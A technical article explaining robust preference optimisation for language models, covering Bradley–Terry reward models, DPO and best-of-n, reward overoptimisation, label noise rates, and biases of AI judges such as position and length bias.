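# Robust preference optimisation through reward-model distillation and ensembles

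## Background: from comparisons to a trained model

Robust preference optimisation is the study of how to train a language model on comparisons between responses when some of those comparisons are wrong, or come from a different population than the one the model will serve. In each comparison, a person or another language model reads a prompt and two responses and picks the better response. Developers collect these choices because qualities such as tact and clarity have no correct answer to check against, but most people can tell which of two responses they would rather receive. Training then makes responses like the winners more probable. A wrong choice therefore makes worse responses more probable, and with some training methods a single wrong choice can change the model a lot. Researchers have tried two main remedies. One corrects the training loss for the expected rate of errors. The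 other first fits a separate reward model, which scores responses, to the choices, and then trains the language model on the scores from one or more such models instead of on the raw choices.

The non-profit laboratory Ai2 (2026) describes preference training as a way to shape how helpful, safe, concise or compliant a model is. It can also have unintended effects. Preference training improved the general capabilities of Ai2's open model Olmo but made it more likely to comply with harmful requests, and the interpretability company Goodfire traced part of that change to training examples that favoured compliant responses. In *Rufus-Air* (2026), Chang, Cheng and colleagues at Amazon made preference training the last of eight stages, after reasoning, coding and tool use, and reserved it for open-ended quality that no program can verify. The stage raised the model's win rate on Arena-Hard v2,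 where an AI judge compares its answers with those of a fixed rival, from 83.1% to 89.1% on hard prompts and from 38.6% to 53.0% on creative writing. NVIDIA's report *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes an "alignment teacher" trained mainly through preference training, for chat quality and calibration with human preferences.

### Preference pairs and the Bradley–Terry model

A preference pair is a prompt x with two responses and a label marking which one the judge preferred. Suppose the prompt asks why the sky is blue. Response y₁ explains it in three sentences, and y₂ covers the same physics in twelve. The judge picks y₁, so the dataset records y₁ as the winner, y_w, and y₂ as the loser, y_l. This one-bit label doesn't record how much better y₁ was or whether a second judge would have agreed.

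To get from such bits to anything like a measure of quality, one needs an assumption about how choices arise. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 as a way to rank items from paired comparisons. (Ernst Zermelo had studied it in the 1920s, and the Elo ratings of chess players are the same model on a different scale.) Each response has a reward r(x, y), and the probability that y₁ beats y₂ depends on the difference:

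P(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The sigmoid function σ turns any number into a probability. A difference of 0 gives 0.5, a difference of 1.2 gives 0.77, and a difference of 3 gives 0.95.

A judge who follows this model exactly will still pick the worse response 23% of the time when the difference is 1.2. Disagreement between judges therefore carries information about how close the two responses are, and isn't necessarily a mistake. It can also be common. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) drew 300,000 labels at random from the Bradley–Terry probabilities implied by a large reward model, and 33.6% of them picked the lower-scoring response.

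Only differences in reward between responses to the same prompt matter. Adding 10 to the reward of every response to a prompt changes no preference probability, so the data cannot determine a zero point. Chang and colleagues ran one reward model over several public datasets, and the preferred responses averaged 17.06 in one and −4.23 in another. They warn against ranking the datasets by such numbers because the scores have no common zero point.

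The model also puts every response to a prompt on a single scale, which is a strong assumption. If one group of judges wants brevity and another wants detail, no single r describes both groups' preferences. The statistical review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) therefore treats the task as inferring a hidden reward from preferences that are noisy and may differ between judges.

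### Fitting a reward model

A reward model is usually a language model with a new last layer that outputs one number in place of a next word. Developers fit it by maximum likelihood: they look for the parameters under which the recorded labels are most probable. This amounts to minimising, on average over the preference pairs, the loss

−log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)).

If the reward model scores the winner 1.2 above the loser, the pair contributes a loss of 0.26. If the label were reversed, the same scores would give a loss of 1.46, and training would shrink the gap between them and eventually reverse their order.

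If 100 judges compare the same pair of responses and 77 choose y₁, the likelihood of their choices is greatest when the reward difference is log(77/23), or about 1.2. But most datasets contain one label per pair or at most a few, as Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) point out in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*. A reward model can then estimate the strength of a preference only by generalising from other pairs with similar responses.

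### The training objective and its solution

Once there is a reward model, the obvious thing to do is to train the policy (the language model, seen as a probability distribution π over responses) to produce responses with high reward. Developers do not do this without restraint. The standard objective is to maximise

(expected reward of a response drawn from π) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where π_ref is the reference model, the fixed model from which training starts.

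The KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model. It is the average, over responses drawn from the policy, of the logarithm of how many times more probable each response is under the policy than under the reference model. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and large when the policy concentrates on responses that the reference model would almost never produce. The constant β sets the strength of the penalty on this divergence. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for the penalty: the reward model is accurate only near the kind of responses it was trained on, and without the penalty the policy may collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

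This objective has an exact solution. For each prompt the best policy is

π_r(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

The policy π_r is the reference model with the probability of each response multiplied by exp(r/β), then divided by Z(x), the sum of these products over all responses, so that the probabilities add up to one. It maximises the objective because writing r in terms of π_r turns the objective into β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π_r). The first term does not depend on π, and the second reaches its maximum, zero, only when π equals π_r.

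Suppose the two answers about the sky are the only possible responses, the reference model gives each a probability of 0.5, and the reward difference is 1.2. With β = 1, the policy makes the better answer e^1.2, or about 3.3, times as likely as the other, so their probabilities are 0.77 and 0.23. These equal the Bradley–Terry probabilities because the two formulas coincide when β = 1 and the reference model gives both answers the same probability. Halving β to 0.5 raises the factor to e^2.4, or about 11, and the probabilities become 0.92 and 0.08. The judges' preference hasn't changed, and 77 in 100 would still choose the better answer, but the policy now produces it 92 times in 100. A small β can therefore turn a moderate preference into near-certainty, even if that preference is mistaken.

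### Direct preference optimisation

Z(x) is a sum over every possible response, and for a real language model nobody can compute it. Rafailov and colleagues found a way around it that also removes the separate reward model. They called the method direct preference optimisation, or DPO. Start from the solution above, take logarithms and solve for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log(π_r(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x).

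Any reward function can thus be rewritten in terms of the policy that is optimal for it. Now subtract the rewards of two responses to the same prompt. Z(x) depends on the prompt alone, so it appears in both expressions with the same value, and it cancels:

r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) = β log(π_r(y₁ | x) / π_ref(y₁ | x)) − β log(π_r(y₂ | x) / π_ref(y₂ | x)).

The Bradley–Terry model needs nothing but this difference. Putting the right-hand side into the reward-model loss, with the policy π in training in place of π_r, gives the DPO loss for one pair:

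−log σ( β log(π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)) − β log(π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)) ).

The policy's implicit reward is β log(π/π_ref). In the example with β = 0.5, it is 0.5 · log(0.92/0.5), or about 0.30, for the better answer and about −0.90 for the worse one. The difference is 1.2, the same reward difference that produced the policy.

Each DPO training step raises the log-probability of the winner and lowers that of the loser, and the update is stronger the more the implicit reward contradicts the label. The method needs no sampling during training, only a fixed set of pairs and two models that can compute probabilities. But it omits the intermediate step in which a reward model smooths over individual labels, and Fisch and colleagues show that the DPO loss can favour extreme policies on pairs with a single label. The same algebra also allows reward-model distillation, which fits the policy's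 implicit reward differences to those of an explicit reward model.

### Reinforcement learning and best-of-n

The older way to use a reward model is reinforcement learning. The policy generates a response, the reward model scores it, the training program subtracts the KL penalty from the score, and an update makes high-scoring responses more probable. The cycle then repeats with the updated policy. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually means this whole procedure, including fitting the reward model.

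Unlike DPO, which learns from a fixed set of responses, often from another model, reinforcement learning trains on the responses the policy currently generates. Chang and colleagues chose it for that reason. They took 75,815 prompts from a public preference dataset, ignored its labels during training, and scored every new response with an open reward model with 8 billion parameters. This only works where the reward model can score the policy's responses reliably. When they tried prompts from a more varied dataset, the scores were unreliable, the reward rose slowly, and the policy got worse at scientific reasoning and at following instructions.

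Best-of-n sampling does not train the policy. It draws n responses from the reference model, scores them, and returns the highest-scoring one. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) works through a case just like the two answers about the sky. If both answers are equally likely, best-of-n returns the worse one only when all n draws produce it, which has probability 1/2ⁿ. The table compares this with the KL-regularised solutions above.

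| Policy | Better answer | Worse answer | KL from the reference model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Regularised optimum, β = 1 | 0.77 | 0.23 | 0.15 |
| Regularised optimum, β = 0.5 | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.41 |
| Best-of-2 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| Best-of-4 | 0.94 | 0.06 | 0.46 |

The numbers are similar, but best-of-n uses only the order of the scores. If the reward difference had been 0.01, best-of-4 would still return the slightly better answer 94% of the time, while the regularised policy with β = 1 would return it only slightly more than half the time.

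Beirami and colleagues proved that log n − (n − 1)/n, which many papers use as the KL divergence of best-of-n, is only an upper bound on it. With two equally likely responses, for example, the true divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69, but the formula gives 1.84 at n = 16. The formula is close to the true value when each response is so improbable that n draws rarely repeat one.

### Overoptimisation and the oracle reward

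A reward model only estimates true quality, so a policy trained to maximise its score will also learn to produce responses that it overrates. Overoptimisation occurs when further training, or a larger n in best-of-n sampling, keeps raising the reward model's score while true quality falls. Detecting this requires measuring the true quality of thousands of new responses, and human labels on that scale are expensive.

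Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided the expense by using an oracle reward (which they call the gold reward), a 6-billion-parameter reward model that stands in for the true preference. The oracle labelled 100,000 pairs, with the higher-scoring response in each pair marked as the winner. They held back a tenth of the pairs for validation, fitted reward models of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters to the rest, and then optimised against the fitted models. Because the oracle can score any response, they could track both scores during optimisation. The fitted model's score kept climbing, while the oracle's score rose, levelled off and then fell. The oracle's score followed d(a − b·d) under best-of-n and d(a − b·log d) under reinforcement learning, where d is the square root of the KL divergence and a and b are constants fitted to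 the data.

Part of this comes from selection. If the fitted score equals the true reward plus independent noise, choosing a high score also tends to select for high noise. If the reward and noise are normally distributed with equal variances, only half of any apparent gain is real. Such noise would slow the rise of the true reward but never reverse it, so Gao and colleagues conclude that the fall they observed needs another explanation, such as errors with a different distribution. More comparisons and larger reward models helped. A stronger KL penalty did not improve the oracle's score at a given distance from the starting policy, and had much the same effect as stopping training earlier. They caution that this result may depend on their training settings, but it is a reason not to rely on β alone to protect against a faulty reward.

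Training without a separate reward model does not avoid overoptimisation either. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the curve for reinforcement learning also fits DPO and related methods, with GPT-4's judgements used in place of the oracle's.

Aouad and colleagues repeated the oracle experiment on a larger scale, with a 70-billion-parameter oracle, fitted models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. With M comparisons, the highest oracle score they could reach grew roughly with the square root of log M, which is only 1.4 times larger at 300,000 comparisons than at 600. This pattern held when they drew the labels at random from the Bradley–Terry model, though the fit was slightly looser. Their theory also implies that the safe amount of KL divergence grows only with log M.

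Oracle experiments probably make the task look easier than it is. The oracle and the fitted models are both language models, and a language model may imitate another more easily than it imitates people. The random labels of Aouad and colleagues are also a mild form of noise, because their errors are independent and fall mostly on close pairs, where mistakes matter least.

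## How preference labels go wrong

Aouad and colleagues simulated judges whose only mistakes came from choosing at random according to the Bradley–Terry probabilities. Human annotators also click carelessly, disagree about what makes an answer good, and reward things that have little to do with quality. AI judges have further failings, such as favouring the first response. How much harm a wrong label does depends on its cause. Careless clicks make a preference look weaker than it is, which more data can make up for. But if annotators share a taste for long answers, the worse response can look like the better one, and more data only makes that wrong ranking look more certain.

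### Four sources of misleading labels

A slip is a label that the annotator would take back on a second look. The annotator may have misread the prompt, hit the wrong button, or stopped reading because the job pays per pair labelled. *RE-PO* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) lists inattention, misunderstanding and low effort among the causes of label noise, along with inconsistent instructions and uneven expertise. Standard methods give a misclick the same weight as a careful judgement, so the paper's training method estimates how reliable each annotator is.

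Even careful annotators give uninformative labels when two responses are nearly tied. If two answers about the blue sky give the same explanation in slightly different words, the annotator still has to pick one, and the label carries almost no information. Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026) distinguish these ties from flipped pairs in *PLC-DPO*. Training should reverse the label of a flipped pair, but it should not push the policy hard in either direction on a tied pair. They count a pair as tied when both responses are good or both are bad.

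Two annotators can also disagree for good reasons. If one wants brevity and the other wants detail, both labels record real preferences. Treating the less common label as noise is in effect a choice to make the policy serve people with the more common preference.

Systematic bias pushes many labels in the same direction. For example, annotators may reward length, a confident tone or neat formatting when these add nothing. There is no sharp line between bias and legitimate taste, since a reader who wants detail may reasonably prefer long answers. Calling a preference for length a bias requires a standard outside the labels, such as whether the answer is correct or what the eventual users would choose.

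Asking annotators to judge the same pair again partly separates these cases. An annotator will usually correct a slip but waver on a near-tie. If two annotators stick to their choices and still differ, the disagreement is probably real. These checks don't detect a bias that all the annotators share, because they will repeat the same wrong choice and agree with each other.

### How often people agree, and the claim that 20 to 40% of pairs are noisy

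A common estimate is that two human annotators agree on 60 to 75% of preference pairs. Two annotators choosing at random would agree half the time, so 75% is halfway between chance and perfect agreement. Some measurements are higher. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) collected about 3,000 expert votes on chatbot answers to MT-Bench, a set of 80 multi-turn questions. People agreed with each other more than 80% of the time, and GPT-4 agreed with people about as often. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) cites earlier work in which human evaluators of generated text contradicted each other on roughly 20% of pairs.

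Agreement rates anywhere in this range can arise even when no judge makes a mistake. For the pair in the previous section, 77 in 100 judges prefer the shorter answer, so two judges drawn at random agree with probability 0.77² + 0.23², or about 65%. If 90 in 100 preferred it, they would agree 82% of the time.

Papers on robust training often open with the claim that 20–40% of preference pairs are noisy. *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) compiles the figures behind this claim from earlier studies. Its only entry for human annotators is 19–37% on MT-Bench. Its entries for AI judges range from 15–34% on MT-Bench to about 41% on Meta's helpfulness and safety data. Its entries for reward models range from about 21% on summaries of Reddit posts to about 37% on the Meta data.

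These rates measure how often one set of labels disagrees with another, so they don't show how many labels are wrong. The human entry is almost certainly a disagreement rate, since its cited source is Zheng and colleagues, who found agreement of over 80%, which leaves a little under 20% disagreement. The entries for reward models combine the models' own mistakes with randomness in the labels.

The noise simulation in the same paper supports this reading. Gao, Alon and Metzler divided an oracle's reward differences by a temperature, drew labels from the resulting Bradley–Terry probabilities, and counted a label as noisy if it contradicted the oracle's ranking. A temperature of 1 gives the plain Bradley–Terry model. Judging by the settings they tested on either side of 1, labels drawn from that model with no added error would count as 20 to 25% noisy on the Reddit summaries and 25 to 30% noisy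 on a set of assistant dialogues.

Later papers stated the claim more firmly. *ROPO* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes unavoidable noise "at levels of 20%-40%", counting both incorrect and ambiguous preferences as noise. In 2025, Cao and colleagues wrote that this share of pairs "may be corrupted or inconsistent". *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2025) cites two other studies for the claim that HH-RLHF, a public dataset from Anthropic, contains more than 25% noise.

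Disagreement rates still give a rough upper bound on slips. Suppose that every pair has a right answer and that each annotator misses it independently with probability e. Two annotators disagree when exactly one of them is wrong, which has probability 2e(1 − e). Disagreement of 19 to 37% then implies an error rate of 11 to 25%, or less if some of the disagreement is legitimate. The calculation leaves out errors that annotators share, because those produce agreement.

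### The biases of AI judges

Much preference data now comes from AI judges, which label pairs of responses far more cheaply than people do. Researchers can also run tests on these judges that would be too tiring for a human annotator.

Researchers test for position bias by showing a judge the same two responses in both orders and checking whether it picks the same one each time. In *Will the Judge Flip?*, Shaik, Villuri and Doboli (2026) did this with four small open models on 534 pairs from *JudgeBench* (2024), a benchmark of hard pairs on which a GPT-4o judge had scored 57%. They made the judges deterministic so that only the order varied. As a control, they repeated 100 comparisons in the original order, and no verdict changed. Swapping the order changed between 19 and 47 of the same 100 verdicts, depending on the judge. The table compares their full results with those of *Are We on the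 Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) and the early test by Zheng and colleagues, who used pairs of very similar answers from one model.

| Test | Judge | Verdicts that change with the order |
|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues, similar answers | GPT-4 | 35% |
| *Are We on the Right Way*, 1,120 pairs | Llama3-8B | 76% |
| | Qwen-3-4B | 44% |
| | Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite | 25% |
| Shaik and colleagues, 534 hard pairs | Qwen3-1.7B | 50% |
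| | Qwen3-4B | 31% |
| | Qwen3-8B | 37% |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 40% |
| Shaik and colleagues, 1,802 MT-Bench pairs | Qwen3-1.7B | 38% |
| | Qwen3-4B | 17% |
| | Qwen3-8B | 17% |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 19% |

Apart from GPT-4, these are small or inexpensive models, and the rates may not apply to the strongest judges of 2026. But they are high enough to matter when developers use such models to label data in bulk. When a verdict changes with the order, the judge is right in one order and wrong in the other. If the developer shows each pair once, in random order, half of those labels will be wrong. On the hard pairs, that alone would make 16 to 25% of all labels wrong.

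The direction of position bias can differ between tests, even for the same judge. *BayesJudge* (2026) swapped the order of answers on SummEval, a collection of summaries. Among the verdicts that changed with the order, GPT-4o-mini favoured the second position in 273 of 329 and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 794 of 908. Yet Yagubyan found that GPT-4o-mini favoured the first position on 21 of 29 questions. A developer therefore can't measure a judge's position bias once and apply the same correction everywhere.

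The way a program reads a judge's verdict also affects measured position bias. Some evaluation programs save time by taking the judge's first output token as its choice, even when the judge wasn't about to give a verdict. In *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) examined 924 pairs on which the judge would have begun with something else. The forced choice changed with the order of the responses on 89.7% of these pairs, compared with 47.5% when they let the judge finish. This shortcut overstated position bias in every condition they tried, so figures obtained with it are best taken as upper bounds.

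Position bias can also be slight. In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026), judges ranked five responses at a time. Across 15,000 rankings, the response in each position came first 17.9 to 22.4% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from an unbiased judge. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) notes that the bias is strongest when the two responses are close in quality, which may explain part of the spread.

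Length bias is harder to measure, because longer answers are often better. Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that contained a numbered list and had GPT-4 add a reworded copy of the list before the original, which made the answers longer without adding content. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each preferred the longer version in 91% of cases, and GPT-4 did in 9%. *Judging the Judges* (2026) runs a similar test on 50 pairs in which the longer response is mostly filler, and adds a set in which the longer response is more complete. Three judges favoured the filler, with scores of +0.24 to +0.44, where zero means indifference. They also chose the more complete response in 88 to 100% of cases, so they could recognise quality but also favoured length itself.

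Human judges also favour longer responses. *MTalk-Bench* (2025), a benchmark of spoken dialogues, measured this bias at 17.3% for AI judges and 12.9% for human ones. *AudioJudge* (2025) tested models on pairs that people had rated as ties and in which one transcript was at least five tokens longer, and every model preferred the longer one. The bias hardly changed the rankings of whole systems, because it mostly affected close pairs and favoured no particular system. In preference training, however, a policy can learn to write longer answers from the close pairs alone.

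The bias towards longer responses is not universal, however. In *Democratic Preference Alignment*, the longer response won only 53.7% of 149,290 comparisons. All the reward models tested in *One Bias After Another* (2026) responded to length, but an older model rewarded long answers while several newer ones penalised them. Efforts to remove the old bias can apparently overshoot so far that a reward model prefers a short wrong answer to a correct one.

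A judge may also favour its own outputs. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 gave its own answers a 10% higher win rate than human judges did, and Claude-v1 gave its own a 25% higher win rate. But the judges also favoured some other models, and GPT-3.5 did not favour itself, so they drew no firm conclusion. A strong model may also prefer its own answer because that answer is better. *Breaking the Mirror* (2025) describes how researchers have tried to separate bias from quality, first with human labels, then with tasks that have checkable answers, and lately with verdicts from models that wrote neither response. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) takes the last approach, using GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 as the outside judges. This design is sensible, but it would underestimate the bias if the outside judges favour the same style as the judge being tested.

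Finally, a judge that samples its output at random may contradict itself. Yagubyan gave GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini 29 questions, each with two answers of similar quality, and asked for a verdict on each 50 times. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts went against the judge's own majority. The rate varied widely, with no disagreement on about 30% of the questions and more than 20% disagreement on another 28%. It took 11 votes for the majority to match the 50-vote verdict with 95% probability. The study is small, and Yagubyan chose close pairs on purpose. He also shuffled the order of the answers between trials, so the 13.6% includes some position bias as well as chance.

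### Random flips shrink a preference, and systematic bias can reverse it

Suppose that a fraction P of careful judges would prefer y₁ to y₂, and that each label then flips with probability ε, whatever the pair. A recorded vote for y₁ is either a true vote that survived or a vote for y₂ that flipped, so the observed rate is

P_obs = (1 − ε)P + ε(1 − P) = ½ + (1 − 2ε)(P − ½).

If the true preference rate is P = 0.90 and labels are flipped with probability ε = 0.2, the observed rate is 0.72 + 0.02 = 0.74. The true reward difference is log(0.90/0.10), or 2.20, but a Bradley–Terry model fitted to the flipped labels estimates it as log(0.74/0.26), or 1.05. Liang and colleagues prove that DPO has the same problem, because the policy with the lowest expected loss reproduces the observed rate instead of the true one.

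On the right-hand side of the formula, flips multiply the distance from one half by 1 − 2ε. This factor is positive when ε is below 0.5, so the order stays the same. At 0.5 the labels contain no information, and above 0.5 the order is reversed.

| True preference P | True reward difference | Observed rate, ε = 0.2 | Implied difference | Observed rate, ε = 0.4 | Implied difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
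| 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.24 | 0.52 | 0.08 |
| 0.90 | 2.20 | 0.74 | 1.05 | 0.58 | 0.32 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 0.79 | 1.35 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

Implied reward differences shrink most where preferences are strong. At ε = 0.2, no implied difference can exceed log(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39, however clear the true preference is. A developer cannot undo this by choosing a smaller β, because the differences do not all shrink by the same factor. A developer who knows ε can correct the loss for it.

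Now suppose that the judges never slip but give a longer response a bonus of 2 points. The three-sentence answer about the sky is better by 1.2, so the judges see a difference of 1.2 − 2 = −0.8 and choose it only 31% of the time. The observed share will usually fall between 22% and 40% with 100 labels on this pair, and between 30% and 32% with 10,000. The extra labels make the estimate more precise but don't remove the length bias, so a reward model fitted to them will rank the worse answer higher.

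When the longer response is better by 1.2, the same judges choose it 96% of the time. If the two cases are equally common, 36% of all labels favour the worse response. Random flips could produce the same 36% without changing any ranking. We can therefore learn little about the damage from the overall noise rate unless we also know which pairs are mislabelled.

Position bias can be systematic or nearly random, depending on how the responses are ordered. If the better response always came first in the dataset, the bias would be systematic. Random ordering breaks the link between position and quality, so the bias acts more like random label flips. Zheng and colleagues suggest random ordering for large datasets, or else asking the judge twice with the order swapped and accepting a win only when both verdicts agree. Shuffling can't remove length bias, because length is a property of the response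 itself. Repeated votes don't remove it either, since a majority of 11 votes recovers the judge's usual verdict, including its length bias, and a panel of judges with the same bias will share the error.

### Three kinds of annotation shift

Preference labels can also mislead even when every label is correct. Annotation shift occurs when the training pairs come from a different distribution than the one the policy is meant for. The distributions can differ in their prompts and responses, in who judges them, or in how a surface feature relates to the label.

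A judge's error rate can change when the prompts and responses change, even if the judge stays the same. Chang and colleagues found that a reward model that had worked on one set of prompts gave unreliable scores on a more varied set. In tests by Shaik and colleagues, Qwen3-8B changed its verdict with the order of the responses on 17% of the MT-Bench pairs but on 37% of the hard ones. A developer who checked this judge on MT-Bench and then used it to label difficult reasoning problems would underestimate its inconsistency by more than half.

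Different judges may label the same pair differently. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini come from the same company, yet they agreed on only 76% of Yagubyan's questions. Even a policy trained perfectly on one model's choices would fall short of the other's standards on some of the remaining questions. Even with the same model as judge, rewording the prompt without changing its meaning changed the majority verdict in 25% of the cases Yagubyan tried.

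In the third kind of shift, a surface feature predicts the label in training but stops predicting it in use. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) gives an example with AI judges that compare two answers about an image. In the original data, the more informative answer was wrong in 32% of pairs, and the judges were right more than 65% of the time. The researchers then removed pairs until the more informative answer was wrong in half of those left, and accuracy fell to slightly above chance. A judge that ignored the image and always picked the more informative answer would score 68% on the first set and 50% on the second, very close to the judges' actual results.

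Here only the proportions of the pairs had changed, not the images or the correct answers. This shift is easy to miss because a test set with the original proportions would not reveal it. Fisch and colleagues introduced a similar link between length and label to compare DPO with distillation.

### What label noise does to the trained policy

Gao, Alon and Metzler ran the first systematic test of how noise in the labels affects a language model trained on them. They had a model with 770 million parameters write eight responses to each prompt, grouped these into four pairs, and used an oracle reward model with 11 billion parameters to label the pairs. They then corrupted the labels at rates from 5 to 50% and trained the model with DPO. They measured the win rate, the share of new prompts on which the oracle scored the trained model's response above the starting model's. They ran the experiment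 on both Reddit summaries and assistant dialogues.

Three kinds of label noise did about equal harm at the same overall rate: flipping labels at random, drawing them from Bradley–Terry probabilities, and adding normally distributed noise to the oracle's reward before comparing. Below 30% noise, each further 10 percentage points of noise lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the next 10 points lowered it by 20 to 30. At 45% noise the trained model still beat the starting model more than half the time, but at 50%, where the labels were useless, it lost more often than it won.

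None of the three kinds of corruption was systematic in the way that a preference for longer responses is, so the finding that only the corruption rate matters does not extend to such biases. A larger β did not help against the noise and sometimes made results worse. Discarding pairs with small reward differences helped against the second and third kinds of corruption, even when it removed over half the data, because those errors are concentrated in close pairs. It did not help against random flips, which are as common on clear pairs as on close ones. The reward differences also came from the oracle itself, which a developer with real data would not have.

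Later papers often cite the study for the claim that 10 percentage points more noise can lower the win rate by 30 points, without mentioning that this happened only at noise levels above 40%. Liang and colleagues also repeat the figure without this condition, although their own DPO results show a smaller drop. They flipped 20% or 40% of the labels in three public datasets, trained two 7-billion-parameter models, and had GPT-4 judge the results. GPT-4 compared the models' outputs with those of an older OpenAI model for the two dialogue datasets, and with the dataset's preferred summaries for TL;DR, the Reddit dataset.

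| Model and dataset | No added flips | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, UltraFeedback | 90.6% | 86.2% | 82.7% |
| Mistral-7B, Alpaca Comparison | 69.8% | 68.3% | 65.8% |
| Mistral-7B, TL;DR | 63.0% | 56.8% | 49.6% |
| Llama-2-7B, UltraFeedback | 60.5% | 56.2% | 54.0% |
| Llama-2-7B, Alpaca Comparison | 51.1% | 46.1% | 44.7% |
| Llama-2-7B, TL;DR | 56.8% | 42.4% | 35.2% |

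Flipping 40% of the labels lowered win rates by 4 to 22 points, with most of the loss on summaries. The original labels also contained errors. If a quarter of them were wrong, flipping 40% at random would leave 45% wrong, well into the range where Gao, Alon and Metzler saw steep losses.

Im and Li explain theoretically why moderate noise does so little. They study how often a model trained with DPO or one of two related losses orders a new pair wrongly. They assume that prompts fall into two groups with opposite preferences, that the language model's vectors for the prompts form two clusters, and that labels flip independently at rate ε. If the clusters are tight and far enough apart, the error on new pairs stays close to zero until ε comes within a certain distance of one half. This distance shrinks roughly as √(log N / N) for N training pairs. Averaging over many pairs cancels the flips,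 as long as correct labels outnumber flipped ones by a margin that is large compared with sampling error.

The number of pairs needed to detect that majority grows with the noise rate ε at least as fast as 1/(1 − 2ε)², ignoring logarithmic factors. Compared with clean labels, that is about 2.8 times as many pairs at ε = 0.2 and 25 times as many at ε = 0.4. Loose clusters require even more. Near ε = 0.5, the error rises almost linearly to one half, where the model is guessing. This pattern fits the measurements of Gao, Alon and Metzler, who found small losses at low noise and steep ones at high noise.

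Im and Li tested the theory by training Llama-3.1-8B on statements about an AI's behaviour, with labels flipped at rates from 0 to 50%. Accuracy stayed high at higher flip rates for "willingness to make acausal trades", where the average vectors of the two groups were 18.3 apart, than for "desire to remove safety precautions", where they were 5.1 apart. A smaller model separated the groups less on both behaviours and was less robust, so the same amount of label noise in a dataset can harm one model more than another.

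The result concerns only the ordering of pairs from the training distribution and does not address the quality of the responses that the policy writes. Im and Li expect it to hold with the average flip rate when some labels are more likely to flip than others. That can be true only if the flips are unrelated to the content of the pair, and the length bonus example shows what happens otherwise.

The guarantee also applies only to the early part of training, before the loss has fallen far. When Liang and colleagues trained for longer, DPO generally got worse on noisy labels. With 20% of the TL;DR labels flipped, Mistral-7B won 56.8% of comparisons after one pass through the data and 48.6% after three.

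## Why DPO turns single labels into extreme policies

The DPO loss is probably part of the reason longer training on noisy labels can hurt DPO. When a pair has only one label, the loss keeps falling as the implicit reward difference grows, so no finite difference minimises it.

### One pair with one label

Suppose one judge compares the two answers about the sky and picks the shorter one. Let d be the policy's implicit reward for the winner minus its implicit reward for the loser. The DPO loss on this pair is −log σ(d), or log(1 + e^(−d)). The last two columns of the table show the factor by which the policy must multiply the reference model's odds of the winner against the loser to reach each value of d.

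| Difference d | Loss | Change in odds, β = 1 | Change in odds, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.313 | 2.7 times | 22,000 times |
| 3 | 0.049 | 20 times | 10¹³ times |
| 10 | 0.00005 | 22,000 times | 10⁴³ times |

The loss keeps falling beyond d = 3, but only slightly. If 100 judges had compared the pair and 23 had picked the longer answer, the loss would start to rise once d passed 1.2, so training would settle there. With a single vote, no opposing votes limit d, so training keeps pushing it towards infinity. One vote is weak evidence for an infinite difference, which under the Bradley–Terry model means that every judge would always pick the shorter answer.

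### Optimal policies that never give the preferred answer

Fisch and colleagues extend this argument to a whole dataset. They assume that no response appears in more than one pair and that the policy has a separate parameter for each response. The loss then splits into one independent term per pair, and each term is lowest at an infinite difference for any β.

An infinite difference requires the loser's probability to fall to zero while the winner's stays above zero. Fisch and colleagues prove that any policy that meets this requirement on every pair is optimal. Such a policy can give the winners very little probability and put nearly all of it on responses that appear nowhere in the data.

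Suppose there is a third answer about the sky, "it just is", which no judge has seen. The reference model gives the two labelled answers a probability of 0.4 each and the third 0.2. We can then compare two policies.

| | Preferred answer | Dispreferred answer | "It just is" | DPO loss, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 0.9 | 0.0009 | 0.0991 | 0.001 |
| Policy B | 0.001 | 0.000001 | 0.998999 | 0.001 |

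Both policies make the winner 1,000 times as likely as the loser, so they have the same loss. Policy B gives the useless answer 99.9% of the time, but the DPO loss has no term for that answer.

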